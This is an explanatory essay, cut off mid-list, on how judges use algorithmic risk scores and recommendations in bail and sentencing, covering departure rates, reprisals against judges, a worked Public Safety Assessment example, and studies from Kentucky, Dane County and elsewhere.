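# Protecting judges who depart from algorithmic recommendations, and making their oversight of AI effective

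## What algorithmic tools tell judges, and what counts as departing

Courts in many countries now give judges software output alongside the case file and the parties' arguments. The software may estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, propose conditions of release, find similar earlier cases, or write the first draft of an order. The law usually leaves the decision with the judge, who can accept the output, ignore it or do the opposite. A *departure* is a judge's decision that differs from a tool's recommendation, and the *departure rate* is the share of recommendations that judges do not follow. Both terms assume that the tool made a recommendation, but many tools make none or only imply one, so whether a decision counts as a departure can depend on exactly what the judge saw.

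Most of what researchers know about judges and these tools comes from American criminal courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the empirical work on risk assessment in bail, sentencing and parole and found it overwhelmingly American. So a finding about bail scores in Kentucky may not apply to a drafting assistant in London.

### The kinds of output, and where courts use them

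The oldest kind of tool is the risk score. It is a *prediction*, an estimate of how likely something is, and it proposes no action. Examples are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use before trial, and COMPAS, the commercial tool behind *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case on risk scores at sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that most of these tools, though often called AI, rest on older statistical methods and work much like a points checklist. They could identify only one deployed system that uses advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

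The PSA is widely used. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that supports courts using the tool. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that New Mexico had it in 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025.

A *recommendation* is a course of action that a tool proposes to the judge, such as release without money bail. Often a rule converts a predictive score into a recommendation. New York's Release Assessment, for example, scores eight factors, and the score guides a release recommendation for the first court hearing. CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026) announced in March that the agency had refreshed the court-appearance data behind the assessment.

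Other tools search for similar cases or use past rulings to predict how a court would rule. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, her report as the United Nations expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, Satterthwaite (2025) lists both among the likely main uses of AI by judges. She gives the example of China, where courts have gone further by building AI into the judicial process with the stated aim of standardising it. The tools also monitor judges' decisions, which gives judges a reason to conform.

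Language models, the newest of these tools, write summaries and drafts. The best figures on judges' use of AI tools generally come from the American federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who answered, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use (30.0%), compared with 15.5% for document review. The response rate was 22.3%, and these figures could be too high or too low, since judges keen on AI and judges hostile to it both had reasons to reply. In England and Wales, the Law Gazette reports that Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose assistant, is available on all judicial devices. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for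 Judicial Office Holders*, reissued in October 2025, sets out potential uses and risks.

### From nine factors to a recommendation

The PSA is a good tool to work through by hand because its whole scoring system is public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed it from roughly 750,000 cases in about 300 American jurisdictions. Court or pretrial staff fill in nine factors from existing records, without interviewing the defendant. The tool then predicts whether, before trial, the defendant will miss a hearing (failure to appear), whether the police will arrest them again (new criminal arrest), and whether that arrest will be for a violent offence.

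Police have arrested a hypothetical 30-year-old defendant for theft. He already had a charge pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction and one felony conviction, neither violent, and has served a jail sentence. He missed two hearings in the past two years and one before that. The points below follow the tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020); a dash means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

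| Factor | This defendant | Failure to appear | New criminal arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 30 | – | 0 | – |
| Current offence violent (one extra point if aged 20 or younger) | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
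| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearings, past two years | Two | 4 | 2 | – |
| Missed hearing, older | Yes | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Total points** | | **7** | **9** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **6 out of 6** | **6 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The last row comes from a conversion table. A failure-to-appear total of 7 points converts to a scaled score of 6, the highest, as does a new-arrest total of 9 to 13 points. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is raised at four or more points. The weights are whole numbers, apparently because the developers estimated them with logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) and rounded the results so that staff could add them up easily.

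Defendants with the highest failure-to-appear score, a 6, are more likely to come to court than the score may suggest. In the two New Mexico districts with usable records, Severson and colleagues found that 48.5% of released defendants with a 6 came to court, compared with 90% of those with the lowest score. The score places a person in a group with a known record, so one released defendant with a 6 who appears does not prove the score wrong. The violence flag is an even weaker guide. *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) explains that the Oregon county calculates the flag but leaves it out of the report judges receive because court officials did not want to mislead the judges.

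A recommendation about what to do with the defendant comes only when a local rule is applied to the scores. Local officials write the rule, which is usually a grid with one score along each side and a level of supervision in each box. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises them to leave detention out of the grid, because detention is a legal question for a hearing, and to speak of "presumptive" conditions rather than recommendations. The judge is still expected to order a presumptive condition unless something in the case calls for a different one, so it counts as a recommendation in the sense used here.

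The New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) does include detention among its recommendations. A 6 on either scale produces a preliminary "No Release Recommended", which becomes final if the theft is serious enough to count as an indictable offence. If it is a lesser "disorderly persons" offence, state law does not allow detention, and the recommendation drops to release with a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week. In Multnomah County, scores of 6 on both scales lead to release at the highest monitoring level, which the county's *Pretrial Reform Briefing* (2023) describes as a weekly phone call and a monthly visit, with electronic monitoring where appropriate.

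| Same scores (6 and 6, no flag) | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| New Jersey, indictable theft | No release |
| New Jersey, minor theft | Release, with a call and a meeting every other week |
| Multnomah County | Release, with a weekly call and a monthly visit |

The comparison is a little unfair, since Multnomah judges consult the grid only after they have decided to release someone. But the two places also differ when both would release the person. If the man had one recent missed hearing instead of two, no older one, no felony and no time in jail, he would score 4 and 4. New Jersey's grid would then assign him a monthly call and a monthly meeting, while Multnomah's would assign only the call.

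Legislators can change the recommendation without changing the score. A New Jersey law enacted in June 2022, with immediate effect, requires pretrial staff to recommend no release for specific firearm offences (New Jersey Judiciary, 2022). A 40-year-old with a clean record who is charged with possessing a machine gun gets the best possible scores, 1 and 1, but the recommendation is still "No Release Recommended".

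In Kentucky, adding a recommendation to a risk prediction changed what judges did. Judges there already received a label of low, moderate or high risk when, in June 2011, the legislature recommended no money bail for the low and moderate groups. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how the economist Alex Albright compared defendants with 13 points, the top of the moderate band, with defendants at 14, the bottom of the high band. After the recommendation was introduced, decisions to set no money bail rose by 50% just below the cut-off and did not change just above it. Because the risk formula did not change, this is fairly strong evidence that the recommendation itself affected judges' decisions, at least for defendants near the cut-off.

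### What counts as a departure

Strictly speaking, a judge cannot depart from a risk score that comes without a recommendation. Before June 2011, a Kentucky judge who set money bail for a moderate-risk defendant was not departing from any recommendation. By July, the same order was a departure because the state had begun to recommend release without money bail for these defendants. Anyone who reports a departure rate for a tool that only predicts has therefore assumed their own rule for which decision each score implies, and should state it.

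Departures are much easier to identify when the tool gives a recommendation, because a clerk can compare the proposed level on file with the judge's order. Multnomah County planned in 2023 to track how often the two match. The comparison should also record the direction of each departure. A judge who adds electronic monitoring to a recommended monthly phone call and a judge who releases a person against a no-release recommendation have both departed, but the consequences of a mistake are very different. The departure rate also depends on the local rule, so it can jump when a county rewrites its grid, even if no judge has changed their habits.

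Similar-case searches fall in between. Departing here means reaching a result outside the pattern of the cases the tool retrieved, such as a three-year sentence when the listed cases cluster around one year. An outsider can see this only if the court saved the list. Satterthwaite relays a warning from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, that judges may come to write their reasons to justify not following the system, when they should be explaining the decision itself.

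Departures from AI drafts and summaries leave almost no trace. If a language model drafts an order denying a motion and the judge grants it, the judge has departed as clearly as one who rejects a bail recommendation, but the final text usually replaces the draft. Rewriting the reasoning while keeping the result is harder to classify. One sensible rule is to count an edit as a departure if it changes the result or a reason the result depends on, but not if it only fixes the prose. A summary proposes no outcome, so the closest equivalent is when a judge distrusts the summary, goes back to the evidence and bases the decision on something the summary left out. Court registers have no field for recording this.

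These are also the tools whose influence is hardest to notice. Satterthwaite observes that a summary that plays down certain evidence may lead a judge to disregard it, and that a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning. A court can calculate how often its judges depart from a bail grid, but it will normally find no recorded departures from a drafting assistant, whether or not its judges are checking the assistant's work.

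### Agreement, error and punishment

Even a good departure rate does not show how carefully judges reviewed the recommendations they followed, because the record looks the same whether a judge studied the case and agreed or simply signed. Some judges may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Satterthwaite sees the greater danger in tools that suggest an outcome, though she adds that judges without training may trust any output too readily. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that American judges often departed from risk tools' recommendations, and that the tools had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Studies of bail scores cannot show whether judges would depart as readily from a fluent draft.

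*Decisional independence* is a judge's freedom to decide each case on law and evidence without pressure from inside or outside the judiciary. The UN's basic principles on the subject, which Satterthwaite quotes, rule out interference "from any quarter or for any reason". That includes pressure from a minister who wants more detentions and from a court president who wants every judge's decisions to match the grid.

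Judges' decisions can still be corrected. Suppose a New Jersey judge releases the man with two sixes. A prosecutor who thinks this was wrong can appeal, and a higher court may reverse the order without affecting the judge's position. Discipline is for *misconduct*, such as taking a bribe. It can lead to a warning, suspension or removal, but the judge's order stands until a court changes it. A mistaken departure is ordinarily a matter for appeal, but someone may treat it as misconduct, or bypass formal proceedings and penalize the judge through a transfer, a missed promotion or a poor evaluation. Any such harm to a judge's position because of a decision is a *reprisal*, a risk that the UN Secretary-General has raised for judges who depart from algorithmic recommendations.

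Whether judges really decide depends on whether they can disagree with the tool safely and whether they are able to disagree well. Protection from reprisal would do little for a judge who has four minutes per case and cannot see how the tool reached its output. More time and information are of limited use if a judge who spots an error fears being passed over for promotion for departing from the recommendation.

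## Finding out what a judge risks by departing

A judge with life tenure and a judge who faces voters next autumn run very different risks when they make the same departure. Anyone assessing those risks has to look at one court at a time, and it helps to consider a particular decision. The best one to start with is the release of a defendant whom the tool recommends detaining, because people across the county may hear about it if it goes wrong.

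### Listing the pressures in one court

| Pressure | What to ask | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Who can complain, and how loosely do the rules define misconduct? | Complaints about release decisions, with outcomes |
| Evaluation | Does a judge lose marks for departures, reversals or slow cases? | The evaluation form and its scoring guidance |
| Promotion and transfer | Who decides, and must they give reasons? | Moves within a year of a criticised decision |
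| Reappointment | Who decides, and when does each term end? | Decisions by year of the judge's term |
| Elections | Does the judge face an opponent? | Decisions by quarter before and after the vote |
| Press and political attacks | Who answers for a judge who may not comment? | Coverage, officials' posts, threats |
| Automatic alerts | What sets one off, and who receives it? | The alert log, and what the recipients did |

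A judge's risk depends partly on how the disciplinary rules are worded. In September 2025 ten House Republicans from North Carolina asked a chief judge to begin removal proceedings against Teresa Stokes, a magistrate in Charlotte. She had released a man on a written promise to return to court, and he later became the suspect in a killing. The Washington Times reported that the grounds for removal include "willful and persistent failure" to perform duties and conduct that brings the office into "disrepute". A single unpopular release hardly looks like persistent failure, but a determined critic could argue that it brought the office into disrepute.

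An evaluation form can discourage departures without mentioning them. Satterthwaite relays the UN Secretary-General's concern that courts may use administrative software to impose efficiency targets. If judges must write reasons when they depart but not when they agree, each departure makes it a little harder to meet a target for cases closed per day.

The prospect of reappointment can affect how judges decide. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (2021) examined votes by justices of New York's Appellate Division. They were 1.6 percentage points less likely to vote for a defendant in the year before a reappointment year and 1.8 points less likely in the reappointment year itself, relative falls of 11% and 13%. A court could run the same comparison on its bail records. If anyone publishes sentencing statistics by judge, those belong on the list too.

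A small number of complaints is weak evidence that judges can safely depart from algorithmic recommendations. If judges rarely depart, there is little to complain about, so the number of complaints is informative only when compared with the departure rate.

### Judges criticised after a release

In October 2024 Thomas Nowinski, a judge in the Domestic Violence Division of Cook County Circuit Court in Chicago, decided not to detain Constantin Beldie, who faced domestic battery charges. The next month Beldie allegedly stabbed his wife, Lacramioara, to death. Critics called for Nowinski's reassignment, and on 21 January 2025 he moved to the Municipal Division. CBS News, in *Cook County judge reassigned from Domestic Violence Division after criticism*, reported that both Nowinski and the division's presiding judge had requested the move. According to WBBM Newsradio's *Embattled Cook County judge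 transferred after releasing alleged domestic abuser*, the chief judge, Timothy Evans, reviewed the case and found that lawyers on both sides had given Nowinski incomplete presentations.

The court had a risk assessment tool, which requires an interview with the defendant. The Circuit Court of Cook County announced in *Cook County Chief Judge Timothy C. Evans issued the following statement* that it would explore one that also includes an interview with the survivor. But Evans did not say whether Nowinski had a score for Beldie. So this is a documented case of a judge losing an assignment after a release, but the release may not have been a departure from a recommendation. It's also hard to tell whether the transfer was a reprisal. A judge may ask to move because the criticism has become unbearable or because an order to move is coming anyway, and the personnel file would look much the same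 in both cases.

The pattern continued in June 2026, when *Chicago cop killing suspect sent back to jail by judge* (Bonavita, 2026) reported criticism of Judge John Lyke, who had released a man on electronic monitoring before the man allegedly murdered a police officer. It is unclear whether Lyke or Stokes had a tool's output to consult.

Judges in this position often cannot respond publicly. In August 2025, Judge Teresa Molina-Gonzalez put Lawrence Reed on electronic monitoring over prosecutors' objections (Shaw Local, 2025). Reed's case later reached federal court following an attack that injured someone. The Circuit Court of Cook County then explained in *Office of the Chief Judge Addresses Electronic Monitoring Procedures Following Recent Incident* that the state's code of judicial conduct barred it from discussing the facts.

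Judges are sometimes criticized before anything has gone wrong. In October 2025 a judge in Winnebago County, Illinois, declined to detain Varianna Parsons, a 20-year-old charged with murder, though prosecutors did not allege that she had carried out the killing herself. Two days later the county's chief prosecutor announced on Facebook that he would challenge the ruling, and commenters denounced it. Parsons was eventually found not guilty, according to End Money Bond's *Not Guilty after 170 Days in Jail Awaiting Trial*, the source of this account. The group campaigns for the Illinois law that ended money bail. Its *Mendoza Exploits Tragedy, Attacking a Cook County judge* describes direct threats against an Illinois judge after an elected official attacked a release decision.

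### A model of the judge's choice

Nearly all of these attacks followed a release. A judge who detains someone unnecessarily seldom faces such attacks, because nobody can observe that the defendant would have committed no crime if released. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) includes this imbalance in a model of bail decisions. A simplified version of the model uses only three quantities.

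Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant, if released, will miss court or commit a crime. Detaining the defendant brings the judge a personal loss of *d*. Releasing the defendant brings no loss if all goes well and a loss of *c* if it goes visibly wrong, so the expected loss from release is *p* × *c*. A judge who wants to keep the personal loss down therefore releases when *p* × *c* is less than *d*, which means when *p* is below *d*/*c*.

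Now suppose that *d* is 1 and that *c* depends on what the tool recommended. A judge who followed a release recommendation can share the blame for a failure, while one who released against a detention recommendation has to explain why. The values of *c* here are invented.

| Tool's recommendation | *c* | Threshold (*d*/*c*) | Defendant with *p* = 0.15 | Defendant with *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
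| Release | 3 | 0.33 | Release | Release |
| None | 5 | 0.20 | Release | Detain |
| Detention | 8 | 0.125 | Detain | Detain |

A judge who puts the risk at 15% releases the defendant when there is no recommendation but detains the same defendant when the tool recommends detention. The judge's estimate of the risk is the same in both cases, and the decision differs only because the recommendation changes the consequences of being wrong.

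Fear of a visible failure discourages judges from releasing against a detention recommendation, but not from detaining against a release recommendation, because a judge who detains still faces only *d*. If protection from reprisal brought *c* back from 8 to 5, the threshold for a judge who wants to release against a detention recommendation would return to 0.20.

The model is crude because Albright assumes that judges bear only reputational costs, which leaves out conscience and respect for the law. Judges can also be attacked when no failure has occurred, as happened after the Parsons ruling. Still, the model isolates the claim that needs evidence, which is that a recommendation changes *c*.

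### What happened in Kentucky

The best evidence comes from Kentucky, where a 2011 law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, a pretrial officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's booking and described the case, sometimes including the risk level, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. Afterwards, the officer had to give the risk level and, where it applied, the recommendation. Judges could easily depart from the recommendation, because the reason they had to give could be a couple of words, such as "flight risk".

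Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the law, so they serve as the comparison group. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share of decisions that set no money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about 50%. High-risk defendants saw no similar rise. McKay gave the 50% figure for defendants just below the cut-off, but in Albright's April 2025 paper it applies to the whole low- and moderate-risk group.

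Albright also made a narrower comparison, between defendants just below the cut-off (13 points) and those just above it (14 points). Defendants at 13 points were already more likely to avoid money bail before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". The gap was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 afterwards. That increase of 6.2 percentage points is the first estimate of the recommendation's effect. Since only 16% of defendants at 14 points avoided money bail, it amounts to an increase of roughly 40%.

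The law also made officers mention the risk level every time, so some of those 6.2 points could come from judges who had not been hearing it before. To find out how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that boundary changed the rate by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. The ratio of these changes suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases.

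That leaves a fifth of cases in which the label might have given the judge new information. At the upper cut-off, the label's effect could be from zero to 8.1 points, so Albright subtracts up to a fifth of 8.1, or about 1.6 points. The recommendation's effect then lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is the paper's main result of a 30–40% increase in lenient bail for marginal cases. The range accounts for uncertainty about the label's effect but not for sampling error, and the data cover less than three months before the law.

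A second check avoids most of this arithmetic. People arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors were obviously low-risk, so a judge could have learned very little from hearing the word "low". Yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright infers that the recommendation reduced the blame that would fall on judges personally for mistakes. Lenient decisions rose where the recommendation applied and stayed flat elsewhere, as expected if it let judges share the blame with the legislature. If it had worked only by informing judges about risk, it should have changed almost nothing, since they mostly had the information already. Albright also cites reporting from New York that judges routinely told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

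The step from "not information" to "liability" is the weakest part of the argument, because other explanations fit the same data. Some judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked, and others may have found it easier to agree than to think of a reason to depart. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin et al., 2022) models a recommendation as a default that decision-makers are reluctant to leave, and fear of the consequences is only one possible source of that reluctance. Albright never observes blame directly, and another version of her abstract refers more cautiously to the "cost of certain decisions" and does not mention liability.

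The Kentucky study also tests only half of the model, because the state recommended leniency or nothing. It can show whether *c* falls when a tool recommends release, but not whether *c* rises when a tool recommends detention, which is the more worrying possibility for a judge who wants to depart. For that half, Albright relies on anecdotes, such as the Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal in 2021 after a man released on low bail killed people. Part of the complaint was that the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

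Even with this cover, Kentucky judges departed from the recommendation in more than half of the cases it applied to, since adding 15 points to 31% gives 46%. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. That report counted releases from jail, whereas Albright counted bail decisions. The society blames the gap on the politics of how judges win and keep their jobs.

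### Before an election

A visible failure is riskier for a judge just before an election, so elections can show how that risk affects decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) compared bail judges who were up for re-election in competitive partisan contests with colleagues who were not. Just before the vote, the judges facing re-election became "much more likely" to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little to improve safety.

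The abstract gives no percentage for the increase. The online appendix by Angelova and colleagues describes a sample of 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of those judges faced re-election in 2017. The tool recommended detention in 20% of cases. Judges released 67% of those defendants anyway, and 88% of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Overall, judges departed from the recommendation in 23% of cases, and a little over half of those departures were releases against a detention recommendation.

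A court administrator who read only an annual report on departure rates would have missed the change around the election. Over the whole period, the judges who faced re-election released 68% of the defendants with a detention recommendation, and the others released 67%. The change appears only when someone lines up each judge's decisions by quarter around election day.

The study fits the model, with a higher *c* before the vote and a lower threshold for release. But judges may have been afraid of releasing people who looked dangerous, and the tool happened to recommend detaining the same people, so the study does not show that judges were afraid of departing from the recommendation itself. The New York appellate justices grew harsher as reappointment approached, even though bail scores play no part in appeals. To separate the two fears, a researcher would need to compare similar defendants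 in the same pre-election weeks, some with a detention recommendation on file and some without.

### Whom the public blames

If judges follow recommendations to avoid blame, it matters whether the public blames them less for doing so. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested this in survey experiments with Americans in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* and found that the public mostly does not.

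All respondents read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. Only the advice to the judge varied. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both recommend either probation, in which case the judge agrees, or imprisonment, in which case the judge departs from the advice. Respondents then rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10. The first study pooled two samples representative of the American population, with 923 and 1,842 people.

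Respondents blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. They also blamed a judge who departed from it more than one who decided alone, by about 6% of the scale. The theory was that departing would increase blame but agreeing would reduce it. Blame did not differ significantly between advice from a person and advice from a machine, and none of these variations affected whether respondents would vote for the judge.

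Ozer and colleagues ran the experiment again in March 2022 with 1,423 new respondents and only the algorithm's advice. The effects were in the same direction but smaller and no longer statistically significant, and there was no significant difference between agreeing and departing. The predicted pattern did appear among a minority of respondents. Those who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted experts least when the judge departed, and about 17% less when the judge agreed.

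Some respondents also seemed to think that a judge who went along with the algorithm had failed to do the job. One wrote that judges "hold the office". The researchers estimate that this view accounts for about two-thirds of the extra blame for agreeing, though they warn that the estimate is not very robust.

These results challenge the idea that *c* depends on the recommendation. If respondents' ratings were all that mattered, *c* would be about the same in every row of the model, and so would the threshold. The experiment doesn't test the basic imbalance in blame between releasing and detaining, because in every version the judge released someone and a person died, so there was no needless detention to compare.

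Kentucky's recommendation may also have protected judges from blame better than the one in the survey. Kentucky judges could point to a statute, while survey respondents read about an algorithm that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed. Voters may be more forgiving of a judge who followed the law than of one who followed software, but neither study tests this.

### Why judges may fear blame that voters do not assign

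Judges can act on their beliefs about the public even when those beliefs are wrong. They are also probably not worried about the average voter. Nowinski's critics did not need the support of most of Cook County to get him moved, and one prosecutor's Facebook post started the attacks in Winnebago County. Nobody in the survey read an attack advertisement, and even if most people don't object to a departure, a judge could still face one angry official, one newspaper campaign or one well-funded opponent who has found the words "high risk" in the file.

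Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) reports a finding by the researcher Esthappan that concern about how a decision would reflect on them was a huge factor in whether judges trusted risk scores. Judges often deferred to the score when a charge seemed to stem from poverty or addiction, since a mistake would do them little harm. They were more sceptical in cases of rape or domestic violence, partly because they thought the scoring missed the danger posed by an abuser with no long record. This complicates the idea that judges use scores as cover against blame, because if cover were all they wanted, they should want it most for the gravest charges. Perhaps a low score gives them too little protection in those cases to be worth relying on.

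A court can measure what its judges fear separately from the actual risk. It could ask them, anonymously, how likely they think a complaint, a transfer or a lost election would be if they released someone against a detention recommendation and it went badly, then compare the answers with its own records on the listed pressures. If judges expect much worse than has ever happened, telling them so would take little effort and might help. If the records match their expectations, reassurance would be misleading, and the court has to change whatever is causing the harm.

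### Alerts about unusual rulings in China

The pressures described so far come from outside the court, after a decision. Chinese courts have built a form of this pressure into their own software. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) describes courts using automated analysis of past judgments to monitor judges and standardise their decisions. Such software compares a ruling with earlier ones in similar cases and issues a warning when the result falls too far from the usual range, even if the defendant never reoffends and no journalist takes an interest. Unusually lenient and unusually harsh sentences can both set off a warning, so in the model's terms it can raise *d* as well as *c*.

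The Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinions on AI reserve decisions for judges. AI may assist judges but not replace them, its output is for reference only, and judges may decline to use it. The opinions also endorse automatic warnings about rulings that stray from the norm, as a tool for managing the courts. A judge in China may therefore be free to ignore the software's suggestion but still have to explain the result to a supervisor.

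It is unclear how widely Chinese courts use these warnings in 2026, or how often one leads to a worse evaluation or a lost promotion, and practice may well vary between courts. For a court elsewhere considering similar software, the important design choice is who receives the alert. An alert that only the judge sees, before signing, prompts the judge to check the reasoning. But if it goes to the person who writes the judge's evaluation, the judge has a reason to avoid setting it off, even when the unusual ruling is right.

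## Checking whether judges' departures improve decisions

A court can use its own files to count departures, but finding out whether they were right takes much more work. Protecting departures should lead to better decisions if judges usually improve on a tool when they depart from it. If they usually do worse, the case for protection has to rest on something other than accuracy, such as decisional independence. The two best studies, both of points-based tools in American bail courts, seem at first to contradict each other.

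### Why it is hard to tell

In a hypothetical case, a tool ranks ten defendants by risk, with number 1 the safest, and recommends releasing the first eight. The judge also releases eight people, but detains number 3 and releases number 9. If number 9 then misses court, that doesn't show that the swap made things worse, because number 3 was in jail and nobody knows what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are observed only for the people whom judges release.

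A court that only counts bad outcomes after departures will therefore find nearly all of them after lenient departures. It also cannot safely assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat described in the police report.

Judges may also have aims beyond the outcome the tool predicts, which the review calls the omitted payoff problem. A sentencing judge must consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. If the judge gives a high-risk teenager a short sentence because youth reduces blame, a later offence does not show that the judge misread the risk. Bail decisions are easier to study, at least where the law tells judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new crimes. Even there, researchers usually measure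 new crime by arrests, which depend partly on where the police look for crime, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider missed hearings a more reliable measure.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first field randomised trial of the PSA ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 first hearings from the trial's first year, with twelve months of follow-up. The tool recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court.

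In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare each decision with the recommendation, even when the judge had not seen it. The percentages below come from the counts in the two papers.

| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
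| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Signature bond, all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Defendant missed a hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |

In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, judges who received the PSA followed its recommendation 75.5% of the time, and judges who had not seen the recommendation agreed with it 70% of the time. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who received the PSA.) Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, presumably because the judge and the tool were using much the same criminal record. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. So a court's report that its judges follow the tool three-quarters of the time reveals very little about the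 tool's influence.

The recommendation had some effect. Judges imposed cash bail about as often as before, but on a slightly different group, which included more people for whom the tool had recommended it. When judges saw the PSA and departed from it, they were more lenient than it recommended 70% of the time.

To find out whether these changes reduced errors, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. The first is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The second is imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomisation makes it possible to compare how often it happened in the two groups. The last digit of a case number has nothing to do with the defendant, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would turn up to court on a signature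 bond. If judges in one group gave signature bonds to fewer of those people, they must have imposed cash bail on more of them.

In the raw counts for missed hearings, for example, 51.6% of all cases without the PSA ended with a signature bond and a defendant who came to court, compared with 51.1% with it. Needless cash bail therefore rose by about half a percentage point. Signature bonds for people who then missed court rose from 23.1% to 23.3% of all cases. Both changes are tiny, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' full analysis, which adjusts for differences between cases, also found no significant change in judges' errors.

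The trial behind this null result could easily have missed a modest improvement or a modest harm, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it reasonably powered. Decisions shifted towards the recommendations in a net 5.6 cases in 100, so even if every change had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 percentage points. By a rough calculation from the raw counts, the margin of error for missed hearings is about 7 points either way. The result is also interim and covers only the first 12 of 30 months.

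Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. For missed hearings and violent crime, its recommendations were wrong significantly more often than the judges' decisions, typically because it recommended cash bail for someone who did not need it. They also tested a large language model as the sole decision-maker, and it did worse than the judges. On this evidence, Dane County's judges were right to depart as often as they did, and probably right to lean towards leniency.

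### Judges compared with a tool at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the most detailed study of departures. They examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its own tool, which scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a hearing and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for new arrest. Judges departed in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

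A judge may depart from the tool's recommendations because she agrees with its ranking of who is riskier but wants to release fewer people, or because she thinks the ranking is wrong. Only a judge who disputes the ranking is claiming to predict better, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct (a missed hearing or a new arrest) would have followed if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who only prefers a different release rate would have the same misconduct rate as the tool in this comparison.

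That still leaves the people whom the tool would have released and the judge detained. Here the researchers used the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random, and that some judges released almost everybody. They worked in three steps:

1. Take all defendants below a given risk score and plot each judge's misconduct rate among those released against the share of that group the judge released.
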